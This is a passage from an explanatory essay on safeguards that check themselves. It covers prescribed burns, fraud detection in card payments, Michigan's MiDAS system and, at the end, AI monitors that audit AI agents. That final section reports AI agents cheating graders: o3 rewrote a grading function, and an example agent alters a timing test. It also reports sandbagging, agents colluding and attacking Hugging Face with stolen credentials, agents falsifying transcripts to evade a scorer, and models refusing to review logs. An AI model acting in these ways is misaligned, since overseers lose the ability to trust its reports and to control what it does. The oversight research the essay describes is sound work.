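Two escapes in one district in one spring suggest that prescribed burns do not escape independently of one another. Drought makes every burn in a region more likely to escape and every escape harder to stop, so the average escape rate understates the danger in a dry year.

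The combined fire burned more than 340,000 acres, about 1,380 square kilometers, and destroyed at least 160 homes and more than 900 other structures, according to GAO. It was the largest wildfire in New Mexico's history. *Wildfire Wednesdays #141*, an account of the aftermath, reports that floods from the burned land killed at least three people. The floods also washed ash and debris into the Las Vegas water supply, which the project was meant to protect from such harm.

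### The national pause and the new rules

On 20 May 2022 the Forest Service's chief, Randy Moore, paused all the agency's prescribed burning for a 90-day review. Burning could resume only under seven new requirements, several of which address mistakes made at Las Dispensas. The official there had authorized burning on any day in April, but officials must now authorize each day separately. Before lighting the fire, the burn boss must record whether site conditions still match the authorization and consider the crew's fatigue and experience. A senior official must be present for the most complex burns.

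The U.S. Forest Service had described the burn boss as "a single point of success or failure", and the new rules allow other people to stop a burn as well. This safeguard provides less protection if everyone relies on the same faulty forecast or fuel estimate.

Staff must also update every burn plan and get it approved again. In *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (2022), the New Mexico Office of the Governor objected that officials had repeatedly approved the old plan without adjusting it for drought. A technical reviewer had also recommended the plan without noticing that the fuller crew calculation was missing. Requiring a new approval will help only if the approver compares the plan with current forest conditions.

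### Weighing a rare disaster against routine benefits

Critics can reasonably object that a 99.84 percent success rate for prescribed burns means little if one failure can destroy hundreds of buildings. Moore replied that without these burns, fuel would keep building up and lead to more large, destructive wildfires. Both points are correct, so whether prescribed burning is worthwhile depends on how often it causes disasters and how much damage it prevents.

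Suppose a disaster on the scale of Hermits Peak costs $5 billion and happens once in ten years. The Forest Service burns about 13 million acres in that time, so the disaster adds about $385 to the cost of each acre. Burning costs roughly $170 an acre in California, according to Stanford, for a total of $555. If 18 percent of treated acres meet a wildfire while the treatment still works, burning has to prevent about $3,000 of damage on each of those acres to break even. That seems plausible around a town or a city's water supply, but less so in remote forest unless the benefit to neighboring land is large. However, Kelp and colleagues found that burning works less well near homes, and an escaped fire there also does more harm.

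The frequency of disasters is the least certain number in this calculation. One disaster in ten years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from once in 400 years to about once in two years, which would put the cost per acre anywhere from about $10 to $2,100. One fire, or a run of years without one, is therefore too little evidence to settle the argument.

Thinning the forest and hauling the debris away would be a safeguard less dependent on fire. Davis and colleagues had only two sites where crews had done this, too few to show how well it works. Machines can't reach steep or remote land, and the law bars them from wilderness areas. Las Dispensas had no workable local market for the wood. Burning the debris in piles keeps the fire smaller, but the Calf Canyon wildfire began as a pile burn.

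The case against prescribed burning is strongest on days near the dry end of the prescription. The Forest Service lists burning in these conditions as a recurring factor in escapes. Avoiding those days would probably reduce the risk much more than the benefit, but it would further reduce the number of days available for burning, which the warming climate is already reducing.

Bellisle and Brown (2026), in *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly*, reported that the administration had created a new federal fire agency and revived a discredited policy of extinguishing all wildfires quickly. That can protect people this summer, but it leaves fuel for a later fire. Dickie (2026), in *Are Multibillion-Dollar Wildfire Payouts Undermining Efforts to Make Forests Less Flammable?*, reported that people who carry out prescribed burns said possible lawsuits and rising insurance rates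 were making their work harder. A burner whose fire escapes may have to pay for the damage, while a landowner who lets fuel build up is much less likely to be blamed for a later wildfire.

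## Fraud detection by machine learning in payments and by automation in benefits

A bank has about a tenth of a second to approve or refuse a card payment, so it leaves most of these decisions to software. This is a looser example of a technology managing its own hazards than prescribed fire, because the software's main connection to the hazard is the payment data banks use to train it to detect fraud. The connection has become closer now that criminals use AI to get past AI detectors. Governments have also automated the search for fraud in welfare benefits, and in Michigan a system that worked without human review produced tens of thousands of false findings.

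### From a payment to a score

The bank's software compares the basic facts of a payment, such as the amount, merchant and country, with the card's recent history. It does this by calculating features, such as the total the cardholder has spent in that country in the past 24 hours. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) added 13 such features to data on more than 30 million real transactions. A standard model's detection score rose from 0.163 to 0.219, where 1 would be perfect. The same model scored only 0.110 at recognizing a stolen card from its first fraudulent payment, before a suspicious pattern has built up.

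The model turns the features into a fraud score between 0 and 1. In a simple model, each feature adds points to a total, z, and the score is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose every payment starts at z = −7, which gives a score of 0.0009. A purchase in a new country adds 2 points, while an unusually large amount and a third purchase within an hour each add 1.5. A payment with all three features has z = −2 and a score of 0.12. If the goods are also going to a new address, which adds 2 more points, the score is 0.5.

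Banks often use more complicated models, such as neural networks or random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. These models can learn that two features together are more suspicious than their separate points would suggest.

The bank then compares the score with its thresholds. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes a system with two thresholds, in which the bank approves payments scoring below the lower one, blocks those scoring above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, it would approve the ordinary payment, send the one that scores 0.12 to an analyst, and block the one that scores 0.5.

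The instant check on a payment has to finish within a tenth of a second, which is too fast for an analyst to review it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the check therefore blocks only the most suspicious payments, and a large share of fraud gets past it. A slower check examines payments that have already gone through, and investigators follow up its alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud.

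### Why most alarms are false

Fraud, like malware, is rare, which makes it hard to catch without bothering honest customers. Its rarity also makes the share of correct decisions a poor measure of a detector. In *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp put fraud at about one card transaction in a thousand and concluded that a detector must be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. A program that approves every payment meets that standard without catching any fraud.

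Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest payments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,795 alarms, 800, about 14 percent, are for actual fraud. The detector wrongly flags only one honest payment in 200, but honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1.

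With a stricter threshold, the detector might catch 60 percent of the frauds and flag 0.1 percent of the honest payments. It would then raise 1,599 alarms, 38 percent of them for actual frauds. The bank would avoid 3,996 false alarms but miss another 200 frauds. The average card fraud in the United Kingdom cost £158 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body. At that average, the 200 missed frauds would cost £31,600, so the stricter threshold is better only if each false alarm costs more than about £8 in staff time and lost business.

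The harm from a false alarm depends on how the bank responds. Texting a customer to confirm a purchase does little harm, so a bank can reasonably send several such messages for every fraud it finds. Blocking the card of someone trying to pay for a hotel abroad is a much more serious mistake.

### Results since the 1990s

According to Machine Learning Times, a small group of banks pooled their transaction data in 1992 so that HNC Software could train fraud models on it. HNC used the data to build Falcon, a neural network that compared each purchase with the cardholder's usual pattern. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994), Ghosh and Reilly tested a different network on two months of a card issuer's transactions that came after its training data. It found about ten times as many defrauded accounts as the issuer's existing rules did, with about a twentieth of the false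 alarms.

Mellon Bank, which installed Ghosh and Reilly's network, expected it to cut fraud losses by 40 percent in 1993, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. Colonial National Bank, a Falcon user, reported that losses from counterfeit cards and from cards that never reached their owners fell by up to 50 percent. Both figures come from early customers of a new product, so they probably show it at its best.

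FICO, which now owns Falcon, reports in its *Infographic* that US credit card fraud fell from 18 cents per $100 of spending in 1992 to about 5 cents in 2012. Banks also improved other security measures over those two decades, so the decline can't all be attributed to Falcon. Such claims are also hard for outsiders to check. Bolton and Hand noted in a review of the field that a detailed description of a method helps criminals evade it, so companies withhold their data and often censor their results.

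The cost of card fraud in Britain fell from 8.4 pence per £100 of spending in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025. UK Finance reports that in 2025 the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud, in which somebody other than the account holder makes the payment. Another £703 million got through, so banks stopped about 70% of the money thieves tried to take. The £1.68 billion reflects every defense the banks have, from passcodes to police work, and does not isolate the effect of machine learning. It also includes payments that never went through, and banks can't always be sure that those were frauds.

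Thieves adapted by stealing smaller amounts from more people. UK Finance counted a record 3.8 million unauthorized fraud cases in 2025, while the average card loss had fallen from £410 in 2015 to £158.

### Criminals with AI

UK Finance keeps a separate count of scams in which criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves. Losses from these scams rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576 million. In a foreword to the report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using AI to write convincing impersonation scams and to open accounts with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or video. Some feed a false selfie directly into a bank's identity check. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions showed a 62 percent rise in scam attempts, while attacks using malware or remote control of a victim's computer declined.

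It is unclear how much of the increase comes from AI. BioCatch and Verafin sell defenses against AI-enabled fraud, and their foreword does not count the frauds that used AI. A statement in UK Finance's press release attributes the surge in scams to both AI and the reach of global platforms and social networks. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* reports that card identity fraud fell by 12 percent in 2025, even though AI had made invented identities more convincing. But UK Finance defines card identity fraud as opening or taking over an account in someone else's name. Invented identities may not fit that definition, so the fall is only weak evidence that banks are keeping up.

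AI-written scams are hard to detect from payment data because the real customer makes the payment, often from their usual phone. Investment scams also tend to start with small amounts that look normal. BioCatch and Verafin recommend watching how customers behave while they pay, for signs that somebody is manipulating them. Banks can also warn the customer, but UK Finance notes that people who trust the recipient are likely to go ahead anyway.

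### Labels that arrive late

One of the most common fraud labels in online shopping is the chargeback, in which the customer's bank reverses a disputed payment. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that chargebacks arrive late because cardholders take time to notice a fraud and dispute it. Until the chargebacks arrive, a fraud detection model can't learn from the newest frauds.

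Nguyen and colleagues measured the delay in a working system and found that only 1 percent of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. UK Finance says victims of some investment and romance scams take years to realize what has happened, so many of the losses it recorded in 2025 probably began much earlier.

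Nguyen and colleagues used the wait before the second check to gather later payments. About 70 percent of defrauded cards had at least three further payments within a day, and a model that used later payments as well as earlier ones detected fraud better. One purchase in a foreign country is suspicious, but if every later purchase is in the same place, the cardholder is probably on vacation. The instant check can't use this method because the later payments haven't happened yet.

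Delayed labels do not always make a bank's measurements misleading. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two cases. A delay that has nothing to do with the model or the label only makes an estimate out of date. But when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer does not remove the bias.

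### Payments that the bank refused

Refused payments are the clearest example of this bias. Nobody disputes a charge that did not go through, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate unless it asks the customer.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example blocks all 5,795 flagged payments and labels them as frauds. Adding the 200 frauds it missed makes 5,995 fraud labels, of which 4,995, or 83 percent, are wrong. A new model trained on them would learn to block the same honest customers. If the bank leaves out the blocked payments instead, the training data includes only the 200 frauds that the old model missed, and the new model may no longer recognize frauds like the other 800.

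The bank could let a random 1 percent of the flagged payments through and wait to see which are fraudulent. Of those 58 payments, about eight would be frauds, at a cost of roughly £1,300. The bank could then estimate, without bias but only roughly, that between 7 and 25 percent of its flagged payments are fraudulent. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate but let more fraud through.

Deng proposes having analysts investigate a random sample of all payments, including those the software would approve or block by itself. The bank automates a decision only if enough recent audits show a low error rate. In simulations on three public data sets, assuming that fraud did not change over time, this method automated 67 to 84 percent of decisions, but analysts still had to review 24 to 46 percent of all cases. Even at the lowest rate, they would review about 241,000 of every million payments,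 far more than the 5,795 alarms in the example and probably more than any large card issuer could afford.

Deng also proves that a bank can't use past evidence to guarantee today's error rate unless it assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes. If the bank approves a group of payments today and doesn't learn the outcomes until next month, the payments could all be honest or all be fraudulent, and everything it can observe today would look the same in either case.

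### One model at thousands of banks

Pooling data gave Falcon far more examples of fraud than any one bank had. The pool has since grown, and FICO says that more than 10,000 institutions now contribute to it. Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence* reports that Falcon protects more than four billion payment cards and is the most widely used fraud detector in the world. A bank that joins can learn from a fraud before it affects any of its own customers, but any type of fraud the model misses can go undetected at every bank that uses it.

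Suppose a detector misses one in five new types of fraud. If ten banks used independent detectors, the chance that a given new type would get past all of them would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they shared one detector, the chance would be one in five. Either way, a new type would get past two banks on average, so sharing a detector does not increase the average loss, but it makes the losses occur together. If pooled data lowered the miss rate from 20 to 15 percent, the average would fall to 1.5 banks. Each bank could therefore be better off with the shared detector even though the banking system faced a greater risk of simultaneous failure.

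A buyer may not know that two products share a model. In 2000 the payments company First Data offered a version of HNC's detector under the name FraudTrap and let its clients resell it under their own brands, according to Internet News' *First Data to Employ HNC's eFalcon Fraud Detector* (2000). Buyers of antivirus software face the same problem when brands share an engine.

There is little evidence that shared models have caused joint failures, though the design of the system makes them a reasonable worry. FICO's and Banking Day's figures show how many institutions rely on Falcon, but neither source describes a fraud that got past the model at many of them at once. Such a failure would be harder to see than the CrowdStrike crash, because the losses would be spread across many customers and banks publish little about what their detectors miss. Banks also set their own thresholds and can add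 their own rules, so their systems differ somewhat.

### How customers and investigators correct the model

Customers are the best check on a payment model because they know, without relying on the model, whether they made a purchase. A chargeback corrects the model when it misses fraud, and a reply to a text message can correct it within minutes when it flags a legitimate purchase. Customers also make mistakes, and some dispute purchases they did make, but these errors are mostly unrelated to the model's.

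Investigators can correct the model sooner than chargebacks do. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that averages the scores of two models. One learns from investigators' verdicts on recent alerts, so it can adapt quickly to new fraud methods, but its training data includes only payments that already looked suspicious. The other learns from older payments whose labels have arrived, so its data is broader but less recent.

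Banks also have a financial reason to listen to their customers. UK Finance says banks refund almost all card fraud, so they pay for most of the fraud they miss. If they refuse too many legitimate payments, customers can use another card.

Contacting customers works badly against scams, because victims sincerely tell the bank that the payment is genuine. Other people sometimes notice signs of fraud that neither the victim nor the model can detect. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 went to their bank branch in Britain because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two men in the van on suspicion of fraud.

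### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency removed most of these checks in October 2013, when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system used fixed rules rather than machine learning. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

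MiDAS looked for conflicts between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. Employers often gave only a total for the quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and then claim benefits. The worker would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight without work, so an honest claim could look fraudulent.

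When MiDAS found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and if they did not, the system recorded that they had committed intentional fraud. It recorded the same finding if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS was the opposite of fail-safe, because when an answer was missing, it made the most damaging decision it could.

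Many of the people it accused had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) gives the example of Teddy Broe, who collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled him ineligible and posted the notice to an account he no longer used. It charged him more than $8,000 and seized his tax refunds in May 2015. It ruled in his favor that November and later returned the money.

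Penalties could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal case is named, faced a penalty of $28,380 on a supposed overpayment of $7,095. If people did not pay, MiDAS automatically claimed their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but it had also recommended spreading wages and making staff less reluctant to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director stopped the automatic decisions around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, the US Labor Department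 told the agency that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make these findings.

The agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes. A bank loses business when it refuses an honest customer, but Michigan collected money from false accusations until the refunds began. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund that received fraud penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

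### What the state's reviews found

The state first reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). People usually quote the 93 percent figure, but in a fuller review the state reversed 85 percent of 40,195 findings made by computer alone, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the first batch belongs to that total, the state reversed about 74 percent of the rest.

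The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the 93 percent figure suggests. Its worst mistake was inferring that claimants intended fraud, which it had no way to determine.

In another 22,589 cases, the computer flagged possible fraud and an investigator then reviewed or acted on it. The state reversed 44 percent of these cases, about half the rate for those the computer handled alone. Human review probably explains some of the difference, but the agency did not refer cases at random, and the referred cases may have had stronger evidence to begin with.

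An error rate of 44 percent is still very poor for findings that a person handled. One reason is that staff could apply the same rules as the software. Partway through the review of these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72 percent of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. An examiner who accepted the average would repeat the computer's error, just as CrowdStrike's validator approved a bad rule because it relied on the same faulty file. In another 15 percent of reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and obtained new information, which takes more work but does not depend on the rule that raised the suspicion.

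MiDAS's rules would have been bad even with human review, but removing that review allowed them to turn a suspicion into a debt, and then into a seized tax refund, without anybody reading the file. Reviewers who could question the averaging and call the employer would have stopped many of these cases, far more than reviewers who only confirmed what was on the screen.

By August 2017 Michigan was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023),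 an appeals court ruled in favor of two of the agency's supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

The agency kept MiDAS but required a person to verify each fraud finding, according to Government Technology. That protects people against false accusations, but a reviewer can't stop a fraudulent claim that nobody flags. When claims surged during the pandemic, the agency flagged too few. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reported that an audit found the agency had overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review as possible fraud.

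## AI systems that monitor and audit other AI systems

Michigan went back to having a person check every fraud finding. Companies that run AI agents can't do the same, because the agents produce too much for people to read. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The transcript of those steps can run to millions of words, so developers have a second AI model review it. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, governments and outside organizations already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment.

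An AI monitor fits the definition of a self-referential safeguard better than most of the older cases. It is the same kind of technology as the agent it watches, and sometimes the same model. The agent also writes some of the text that the monitor relies on as evidence.

### What a monitor reads

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program run faster. This proves hard, so the agent changes the test that times the program and then reports that the program is twice as fast. A monitor that reads only the agent's outputs sees a final report that looks fine. A monitor that also reads the agent's actions can find the change to the test, but it has to work out whether the change was a legitimate repair. The agent's written reasoning could show that it wasn't, if it includes a remark such as "changing the timer would be easier."

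A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues also considered the method promising in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. A model may not write down everything that influences what it does, and changes in training can make its written reasoning less informative.

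The developer tells the monitor what to look for, such as mistakes or actions the agent had no permission to take. The monitor usually returns a suspicion score, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that review transcripts after the agent has acted and pass suspicious ones to people, who judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. Other monitors check an action before it takes effect. They have less evidence to work with than a later review, but only they can block the action before it does harm.

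*How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors given less to read often outperformed monitors given all of an agent's reasoning and tool use. One remedy was to extract the relevant material from the transcript before judging it. In one set of sabotage tests with a small model as the monitor, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. The gain varied between settings, and in some the method did about as well as the alternatives.

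### Why the monitor is often a relative of the agent

In 2025, Google DeepMind planned to delegate some of its oversight to cheaper AI judges. A cheap monitor can read every transcript and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive model or a person, but these reviewers won't see any misbehavior the monitor misses. If the monitor catches 80 percent of misbehavior and the reviewers recognize 95 percent of the misbehavior it passes on, the two stages together catch 76 percent.

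By November 2026, monitors had become the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, and developers often built them from their own internal models, according to Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). A company can use its own model immediately, without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. But a monitor that comes from the same training as the agent may also have the same weaknesses.

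The Apollo researchers proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent running without authorization, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. A company could meet the first claim and still fail the others, since running a monitor everywhere does not make it accurate or trustworthy.

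### How much misbehavior monitors catch

Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires cases where the correct answer is known. METR had human reviewers label transcripts of AI agents working on its tests, and Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used those labels to evaluate five AI models as auditors. They set the threshold so that an auditor wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest transcripts. The strongest auditors then caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80 percent of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

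Asked to write a program to solve a contest problem, OpenAI's o3 model changed the grading function to pass every answer. It stated plainly in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept every submission. Every auditor that reviewed the transcript agreed with the human reviewers that o3 had cheated.

These results are good evidence that monitors can recognize real misbehavior, because o3 had cheated on an actual test of its abilities. The sandbagging result is less realistic, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning. An agent that chose to do badly on its own might leave different traces.

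A monitor that detects 80 percent of misbehavior is useful, but if misbehavior is rare, most of its alarms will be false, as in fraud detection. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sabotage. The monitor would catch 80 of these and also flag 4,995 honest transcripts, so reviewers would read about 63 flagged transcripts for each real case. Hall and Thompson concluded that it was not feasible to catch nearly every case of misbehavior with the models they tested.

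They thought the auditors would be much more useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. If the error rates are known, one can correct for them. When a monitor flags a share *f* of all transcripts, the estimated share with misbehavior is

(*f* − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

If the monitor flags 8 percent of transcripts, the estimated share of bad transcripts is 4 percent, even though nobody knows which flagged transcripts are bad. The correction works poorly for rare behavior. With 100 bad transcripts in 100,000, the monitor flags 5.075 percent, and nearly all of those flags are false positives. If the actual false-positive rate were 5.1 percent instead of the assumed 5.0, the estimate would be more than twice the true number.

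Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A refusal is a kind of false negative, because the transcript goes unreviewed unless the surrounding software treats the missing answer as an alarm.

In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a fairly favorable personal assessment of oversight. When AI systems deliberately do bad things, Taylor wrote, "they can usually be caught," for example because their written reasoning shows it or because they admit it. Taylor added that today's conditions might be easier than future ones.

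### Auditing the Hugging Face attack

The largest public test of AI auditing followed an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

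OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If the average transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

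The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts for patterns, often by directing large groups of other agents, and picked out passages for people to inspect. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

METR called these agents "often-unreliable." One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but short passages were difficult to interpret without a lot of context, so they had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

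More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case. It made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

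About 5 percent of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was sometimes auditing copies of itself. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Their most reliable checks compared one record with another. For example, they took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They also worked out when individual actions had happened and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

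Many transcripts had gaps, and about 7 percent contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents had wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, which gave them a reason to tamper. An auditor can therefore affect the evidence it relies on if agents know or suspect it is there.

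METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But nobody had that much time, and METR considered a similar investigation completely infeasible without AI. The AI auditors were therefore worth using even though they were considerably worse than people. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning, tools and actions.

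### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

A second AI model adds little protection if it misses what the first one missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It builds on error consistency, an older measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance.

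Suppose models A and B each answer 90 percent of questions correctly:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 85% | 5% |
| A wrong | 5% | 5% |

They are right together or wrong together on 90 percent of the questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Error consistency is the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

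(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they are always right or wrong on the same questions. Raw agreement would be misleading because two very accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated.

Goel and colleagues' measure, called CAPA, makes two changes. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer instead of only its top choice. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If the models give the correct answer average probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each question has *n* options, the expected agreement is

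*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

The agreement expected by chance is about 0.813 for two fully confident models that are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with four options. CAPA for A and B from the table is 0.46 if they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and 0.20 if their wrong answers always differ. The difference matters for oversight because a monitor that makes a different mistake from the agent will disagree with it, and the disagreement can alert someone.

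### Judges that favor similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges are lenient toward models that resemble them. They gave 8,707 difficult exam questions to 39 models. Nine models then judged whether the written answers were correct, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

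Some of the higher scores were deserved, since capable models are often both similar to a capable judge and correct. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges, but it remained statistically significant for every one. In one comparison, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model only 67 percent, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41 percent).

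A likely explanation is that a judge without an answer key relies on its own beliefs. If it shares a mistaken belief with the model it is judging, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because judges favored all models with errors similar to their own, not only models from the same family.

Across 180 training runs with 12 pairs of models, a strong model also learned more from a weaker model's labels on tasks where the two differed more. As popular models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike. This could offset part of the benefit of better monitors, which make fewer mistakes but may be more likely to share the remaining ones with the models they monitor.

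The study tested models that were current in early 2025 on exam questions, so it is only indirect evidence about monitors that look for sabotage today. But later research has found the same overlap in errors. The AI-written programs discussed earlier failed together more often than chance would predict, and a much larger comparison of models in 2026 found a median CAPA of about 0.5.

### Shared difficulty or a shared defect

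That comparison also produced the best counterargument. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) analyzed records of 395 models on 27,842 test questions and found a median CAPA of 0.498 between pairs of models. After adjusting for estimates of how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, or practically zero.

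Most of the overlap was therefore consistent with the same questions being hard for all the models, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs would predict. Explaining it did not require a hidden flaw that the models had inherited from one another or from shared training data.

Two limits make this less reassuring. Only about 4 percent of the possible pairs of models had enough results in common to compare. More importantly, Zinner estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had the same blind spot on some questions, those questions would look difficult, and adjusting for difficulty would hide the blind spot. Giving the questions to people could distinguish blind spots from real difficulty, since a question that people find easy and every model gets wrong probably points to a defect in the models.

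Zinner also tested ten AI services on 1,500 new questions and, after adjusting for difficulty, still found a small but statistically clear dependence of 0.068 between different model families. When models received severely conflicting instructions, they failed together 4.3 times as often. Company names poorly predicted which models failed together, so a buyer cannot work out how many independent checks a system has by counting vendors.

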